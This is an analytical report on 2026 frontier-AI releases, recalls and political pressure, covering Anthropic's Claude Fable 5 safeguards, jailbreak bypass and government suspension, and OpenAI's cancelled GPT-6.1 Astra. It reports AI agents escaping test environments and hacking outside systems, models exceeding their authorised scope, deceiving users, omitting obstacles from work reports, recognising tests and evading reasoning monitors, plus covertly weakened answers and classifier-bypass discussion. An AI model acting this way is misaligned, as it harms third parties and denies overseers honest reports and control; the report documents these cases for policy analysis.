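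Mythos Preview probably helped bring about the executive order. The model had led the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to act within a day, and the order dealt with the same danger. In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) wrote more cautiously that the order followed "heightened attention to frontier-model cyber capabilities". GPT-5.5 and other advanced models had contributed to that attention, and objections from officials and industry shaped the final text. On this evidence, Trump might have acted even without Anthropic's announcement.

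The order also resembles Project Glasswing, since trusted partners get a model before everyone else. The order partly addresses Schneier and Lie's complaint that one company was making the choice alone, because the government can now take part. It doesn't help academics or small software projects unless somebody selects them as partners.

### Alarm in place of anger

By keeping the model from the public, Anthropic avoided the kind of backlash xAI faced after ordinary users did visible harm with a product open to anyone. Whether a general release in April would have led to serious attacks is unknown. The institute's tests suggest that weakly defended networks would have been at risk. Repairs were slow, so many of the flaws would still have been open.

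Withholding the model did not prevent alarm, and Anthropic's announcement caused much of it. The leak in March had already revealed that the company considered the model dangerous, but the urgent meetings came only after Anthropic had briefed officials and published its evidence. Keeping quiet would have caused less alarm but also given software makers less warning. Most of the officials' demands were directed at banks and other businesses rather than Anthropic, and called for better defences, which the company had wanted.

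The backlash against Anthropic itself was smaller and concerned trust and access. Many researchers had wanted OpenAI to release GPT-2 in 2019, but even critics such as Schneier and Lie did not ask for a general release of Mythos Preview. A likely reason is that the evidence of danger was stronger for Mythos Preview. Developers had also grown used to closed models by 2026, and a program that can break into computers is easier to fear than one that writes made-up stories.

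Anthropic could reduce the complaints about access without opening the model to everyone. It extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In October it moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access. Security professionals could apply to join, but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

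## Claude Fable 5, its hidden limits and its recall, June 2026

Anthropic had said in April 2026 that it hoped to release models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Safeguards allowed it to release one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, but two backlashes followed within four days. AI researchers were furious about a safeguard that would secretly weaken the model's help with building advanced AI, and Anthropic apologised. A reported weakness in the safeguards then led the US government to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone until 1 July. A stricter safeguard helped to end the government's order.

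### One model in two versions

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Mythos 5 would help these approved users find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers that kept it from doing such work. Anthropic said it could now release such a capable model because of these safeguards. Cost may have mattered too, since both new models cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

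When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened with most requests about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic no longer thought that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outside testers invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden help. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

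The company also kept all conversations with the model for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Some business customers disliked this. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of the storage rule.

Anthropic warned at launch that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Users complained, and even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

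### The limits that users could not see

The angriest reaction was to a passage in the model's 319-page system card about a fourth group of requests.

| Subject of the request | What happened at launch | Did Anthropic tell the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry, in most cases | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes |
| Copying Fable 5's abilities into another model | Opus 4.8 answered | Yes |
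| Building the most advanced language models | Fable 5 gave a less effective answer | No |

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced Anthropic's original wording. Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness by changing the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version. The limits covered work such as setting up the computer systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

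The limits could affect a much larger share of requests than that average among the organisations they were meant for. If those organisations sent 1% of all requests, about 3% of their requests would get weakened answers, and if they sent only 0.1%, 30% would.

Anthropic gave a safety reason in the system card, saying it worried about helping other developers build powerful systems that were as risky as its own but lacked matching safeguards. It was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that classifiers would enforce this rule against those most willing to break it.

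Critics began posting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they included both researchers who had long disliked Anthropic's closed models and safety experts who usually agreed with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science and therefore anti-safety. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, joked about a model that would turn a little stupid whenever research on Alzheimer's disease reached the part about AI. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the restrictions as meant to keep out Chinese laboratories but says they enraged Western researchers instead.

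Anthropic backed down almost immediately. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. By 11 June the company had revised the system card to say that flagged requests about building advanced models would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests.

### Secrecy and motive

A user who is openly refused loses little more than the time it takes to try another tool, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for days before discovering that it is poor. Weakening the answers to even a tiny share of requests can also damage trust in many others, because a researcher whose training code fails can't tell whether Fable 5 made a mistake or gave a deliberately weakened answer.

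Suspicion of a commercial motive made this worse. Limits on hacking and biology protect people outside the company, and Anthropic loses some business by imposing them, but a limit on building advanced models also protects Anthropic from competitors. The company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release, and a heading in its system card referred to "competitive use safeguards".

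Jeremy Howard, who had seen merit in both sides of the GPT-2 dispute in 2019, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others. He thought this would both advance the technology and concentrate power. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly.

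Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk, took a milder view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether commercial, safety-related or both, to stop others from using the model to build rivals. He saw hiding the limit as the serious mistake, and Anthropic had fixed that within 48 hours. Willison welcomed the change but wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that it would be much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

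The product's visible limits affected perhaps one session in twenty, far more than the hidden limit did, but drew grumbling rather than outrage. Anthropic's reputation can't explain the difference, because the company, the model and the week were the same. But the visible limits also covered more obvious dangers, and the hidden one affected AI researchers, who have large audiences online, so the comparison can't show how much of the anger came from secrecy alone. When Anthropic removed the secrecy and kept the restriction, Mowshowitz was content and Willison was not, which suggests that both mattered. There was little time to find out which mattered more to everyone else, because the model went offline the next day.

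The backlash also depended on Anthropic's disclosure, since critics learned of the hidden limit from the system card. If Anthropic had not disclosed the limit and someone else had discovered the weakened answers, it would have had to explain both the limit and its silence. A company could still conclude from the backlash that it should disclose less, but it would be taking that risk.

### The order of 12 June

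While researchers argued about the system card, a team at Amazon testing Fable 5's protections against hacking found a way around some of them and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, in a call he had scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

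The two sides disagree about what followed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited an official as saying the government had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly.

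In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

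Mistrust between Anthropic and the US government had been growing for months, and they were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cited a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later told the government it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

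This history may explain why the government also blocked Mythos 5. Anthropic had removed that version's hacking safeguards for approved users, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about Mythos 5.

### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks described the technique as a step towards a working cyber weapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had taken the report seriously and paused access. Officials also had reason to react more strongly than they would have to a flaw in another product, because Anthropic had spent two months telling them that models of this class were unusually dangerous.

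Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fuller account on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

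Anthropic was defending its own product, but some security experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at the company's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own systems ask every day. Hendrix reported in *Alex Stamos on why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos ban* that a group of security leaders organised by Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, had urged the government to reverse its decision.

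The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's examples did not add to the danger, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have unlocked. The method had still got past the safeguards, and an official who learned of it on Thursday night could not know how much more it could do. By 30 June, after more than two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that the method had exposed nothing beyond the abilities of other models.

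### The safety margin

Much of the disagreement stems from how Anthropic set its classifiers. The company blocks requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

Suppose users send 100,000 harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones. These invented figures show what a wider margin might do:

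| Invented example | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 500 | 20 |
| Ordinary margin | 2,000 | 5 |
| Large margin | 5,000 | 1 |

Moving from no margin to the ordinary one blocks 1,500 more harmless requests and catches 15 more dangerous ones, or 100 false alarms for each extra catch. Moving to the large margin blocks another 3,000 harmless requests and catches four more dangerous ones, or 750 false alarms for each extra catch. The large margin may be justified if a single missed request could help someone attack a hospital, but not if it would reveal only a minor flaw. With the large margin, 98% of the requests that the classifier blocks are harmless, which is why so many users feel it has misjudged them.

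The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. For example, a classifier might score each request's danger from 0 to 100 and block everything above 30, even though only requests scoring 60 or more are truly dangerous. A trick that lowers scores by 20 points would let through a request that normally scores 45, but a dangerous request scoring 60 would fall only to 40 and still be blocked. A universal jailbreak is more like a trick that lowers every score by 70 points, which would let through even a request that normally scores 100.

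Anthropic placed Amazon's method in the first group because it had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which the company blocked out of caution, and had not reached the abilities that the classifiers were mainly meant to block. On that view, a wide safety margin allows more harmless bypasses, because it blocks more harmless requests. Each bypass still counts as a jailbreak, and someone outside the company who hears only that word can't tell whether it is serious. Anthropic's caution may therefore have helped give the government its grounds for the recall.

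### Legal and political objections

The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which it had used to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under that law, the department can privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Letting a foreigner see controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known use of such powers against a particular advanced AI model.

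Lawyers doubted that the law allowed the department's ban. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the department applied its ban to foreigners from all countries. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

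Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. Export law covers information that people need to develop or use controlled items, and he thought this might include some of a model's answers about cyberattacks. But he argued that a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, presumably because existing law did not clearly cover it.

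Other critics objected to the secrecy. When Anthropic announced the shutdown, the government had not published the letter, its evidence or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that this secrecy fed speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. An administration official gave Axios a different explanation, that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. That week, researchers had similarly criticised Anthropic for imposing a restriction without explaining it, and had suspected its motives.

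The order put Anthropic in an awkward position because the company wanted the government to have this kind of power. In an essay published two days earlier, Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing of advanced models and government power to block unsafe ones, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who usually opposes AI regulation, agreed that Anthropic had invited controls but called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

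The order also angered people abroad. Organisations in allied countries had been using Anthropic's models to find flaws in important systems, and they suddenly lost access to the newest models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". These critics saw the danger in Washington's power to switch the model off rather than in anything the model might do.

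### What brought the model back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later with the order still in place. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Whether the remaining responses are useful matters because people can try more than once. If a method worked 1% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Monitoring could catch that person before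 they succeeded.

The new classifier addressed the government's complaint, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, which made the users' complaint worse. It probably did not make the public much safer. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests were right, Opus 4.8 could still find the vulnerabilities that the classifier stopped Fable 5 from finding.

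Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reported that they found both sets extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already rated the old safeguards that highly, the technical repair may have mattered less than the promises that came with it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

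Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that a continuing risk of shutdown could have spoiled the company's plans to go public. AEI's *The Mythos moment and the reordering of AI governance*, an essay from a Washington think tank, concluded that the Commerce Department had coerced Anthropic into changing its safety rules. As with ChatGPT's return to Italy in 2023, nobody can separate the effect of the safeguard from that of official approval.

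To prevent a repeat, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed rating each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would have scored low on how far it went beyond existing tools. With an agreed scale, the company and the government could at least have argued about the same measurements on 12 June.

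### GPT-5.6 and the new caution

The effects soon reached OpenAI. According to The Information, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Two White House offices had made the request while they worked out how to test new models under the president's executive order of 2 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

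OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company's own rules did not call for this limit. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found the beginnings of attacks on two web browsers in testing but had not produced a working one. OpenAI therefore placed it below its "Critical" level for hacking. The company had also used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own safeguards, and it used a larger model to review risky conversations and withhold answers.

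OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and the quickest route to a wide release, but it did not want this kind of approval to become the long-term default. Altman wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought best. It is hard to say how free the choice was, because the government had shut down a competitor's model less than two weeks earlier. The day after the Fable 5 order, one person had predicted to Axios that companies would no longer risk defying the White House.

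Critics mostly blamed the government rather than OpenAI. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, had already described the government's use of existing powers as a "backdoor licensing regime". Ball complained that it had no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. With no published criteria and no right of appeal, officials could favour one company over another without outsiders being able to tell.

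GPT-5.6 became available to everyone on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access. This disrupted ordinary users for less time than the suspension of Fable 5, and it did not take away a model they were already using. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that Altman approved of the government looking for problems in new models, as long as companies could understand the process. He did not say what OpenAI had changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

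## Models held back and political demands, autumn 2026

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. On 28 September it called off GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Two months later Anthropic paused general releases of its most advanced new models. Political pressure grew over the same months. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed both companies, nonprofits sued them, members of Congress proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous models, and the European Commission prepared investigations. Many of the complaints were about what models had done during testing, which holding back a product does little to address. The growing pressure is therefore weak evidence that caution failed to calm people or that it alarmed them.

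### Break-ins by models under test

The trouble started with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and using websites. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the language-software company. An OpenAI agent had also got into Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the public did not learn of this until late September. These were test models, so withholding them from release would not have protected anyone.

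OpenAI then slowed down twice. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was delaying Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them, but dropped that promise in February.

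OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections.

Six days later Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman to complain that the company's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another, and that it had reportedly restricted independent auditing of these failures (Blumenthal, 2026). He also objected that GPT-6 Astra was reportedly harder to audit and more prone to deception than earlier models.

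### Why OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and would have run ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI had built it to handle harder tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its standard for "staying within scope and authorization" or for telling users what work it had done. Her other reason was that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) added that it went beyond what people had asked for without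 checking back with them. Jain said it had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy.

The two faults are worse together. Suppose somebody asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent uses a colleague's password to change a server it wasn't meant to touch. An honest report would let the user undo the change. If the agent reports only that the repair worked, the user may not learn about the change until something else breaks.

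Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by "scope" and "authorisation". Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's in London, said OpenAI's disclosure did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behaved as intended. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had reduced this fault or had become more willing to accept it.

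Zvi Mowshowitz had taken a fairly mild view of Anthropic's hidden limits in June, but he was more worried this time. He argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI was losing ground if its models only matched earlier scores, because he expected tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI had found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested, which may lead a model to behave better than it would in ordinary use. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

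### A welcome with conditions

Scientists who commented the next day approved of the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists, Barez called it "great news" that companies would stop a release after poor safety tests. Baronchelli found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

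They also wanted more than the cancellation. Barez called for independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to pass the test that exposed a fault may not remove the cause. Baronchelli's research suggested another weakness in testing, which is that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of individual agents do not predict.

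The scientists disagreed about slowing down. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown and wanted people to work out how to use one. Baronchelli wanted to slow the use of risky models while research on them continued. Denis Newman-Griffis, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thought governments should set enforceable rules and that slowing down was beside the point. He said the more AI companies talked about slowing down, "the less change we see".

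Politicians responded similarly. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, welcomed the cancellation but said that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He also said he had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, which was by then on sale, and was still waiting for answers (statement reposted on a discussion site by lamplighter, 2026, in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*).

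Other politicians had made demands before the cancellation. In August Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause the development of advanced AI. In September the Democratic state lawmakers behind safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on companies to agree on a pace of development and let outsiders verify it, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The lawmakers cited the hacking of Hugging Face.

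Concern about AI companies crossed party lines, but the best evidence of this predates the cancellation. In a press release republished by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal promoted a bill to require independent audits that he had introduced in 2025 with Josh Hawley, a Republican. The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, under a Republican administration.

### Doubts among staff and the pauses of 30 November

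On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

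With that many sources, the report is hard to dismiss as the view of one or two unhappy employees. But it doesn't give the share of staff who agreed, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The headline's claim that the models were too powerful "to ever release" is also stronger than the claim that nobody yet knows how to release them safely, and Anthropic's next move was consistent with the weaker claim.

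Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). Anthropic would delay the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). It paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones) until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

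In June, Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic giving its own researchers an advantage over others. The 14-day wait partly addresses his objection, but it is short, and smaller-scale research continued during the training delay.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. At that rate, each week of delay in training postpones them by about 8 to 12 hours. The pause in releases probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have a month earlier, because the company had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and customers kept the models they had.

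On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

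An agreement of this kind would make it easier for companies to hold back, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that carries on. The agreement needs a measure that everyone accepts. TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* had warned that without measurable thresholds, independent oversight and clear rules for restarting, a pause could be too vague to enforce or too restrictive to last.

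OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and had featured in the dispute over GPT-2. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but criticised the choice in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily manipulate it. A limit on it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

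### What each demand was about

| Demand | Main complaint | Would holding back a new model answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Companies may have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them | No, because it concerns past conduct |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Companies are developing a technology that their own leaders call a threat to humanity | Only partly, because development continues |
| Bills in Congress | Companies decide for themselves what is safe | No, because holding back is also the company's decision |
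| Planned European investigations | Agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems | No, because the hacking happened during testing |

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A false promise about safety can count as deceptive, so a company that advertises its caution faces some legal risk if its conduct doesn't match.

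On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reported that the nonprofits wanted the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' leaders on AI's danger to humanity.

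By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals before it, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

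The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican backer, most directly addresses the summer's events. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

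Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers think a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such testing, which would let the Commission police the products these companies sell but not the tests in which these incidents happened.

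### Jobs, data centres and company power

Some hostility to AI has nothing to do with whether a particular model is safe. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The first of OpenAI's break-ins came a year later, so they cannot have created this unease, although they may have added to it.

Worry about jobs is one possible source of backlash. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. People worried about this gap have little reason to welcome better safety tests, because a model that stays within its instructions and reports honestly is also a better substitute for a junior employee.

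Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, were also a political issue. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow data centre construction. The report doesn't show how many people voted on the issue. A company that shelved one model could still need the same data centres for the next.

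Anger at the companies' power is harder to separate from anger at releases, because deciding whether to release a model is one use of that power. On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, supported keeping people in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Delaying training does not resolve this dispute about who should govern.

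### Did restraint change the pressure?

The dates rule out some explanations and leave others open.

| Date in 2026 | What developers did | What critics and governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack | |
| 7 August | OpenAI delayed Astra | |
| About 10 August | | Sanders threatened Senate action |
| 18 August | OpenAI paused some model work | |
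| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | |
| 9 September | | Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| Mid-October | | FTC confirmed its subpoenas |
| 12 November | | Nonprofits sued five companies |
| 17 November | OpenAI published GPT-6.2's system card | |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced its pauses, OpenAI proposed limits | |
| 4 December | | Bloomberg reported Europe's planned investigations |

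Holding back a model did reassure some people, at least about that decision. Van Hollen and the scientists praised OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but they still demanded outside rules or oversight. These positions were consistent, because a voluntary cancellation shows that a company will sometimes stop and also that nobody else could have forced it to. Critics might have asked for more if OpenAI had released the model and it had misled its users.

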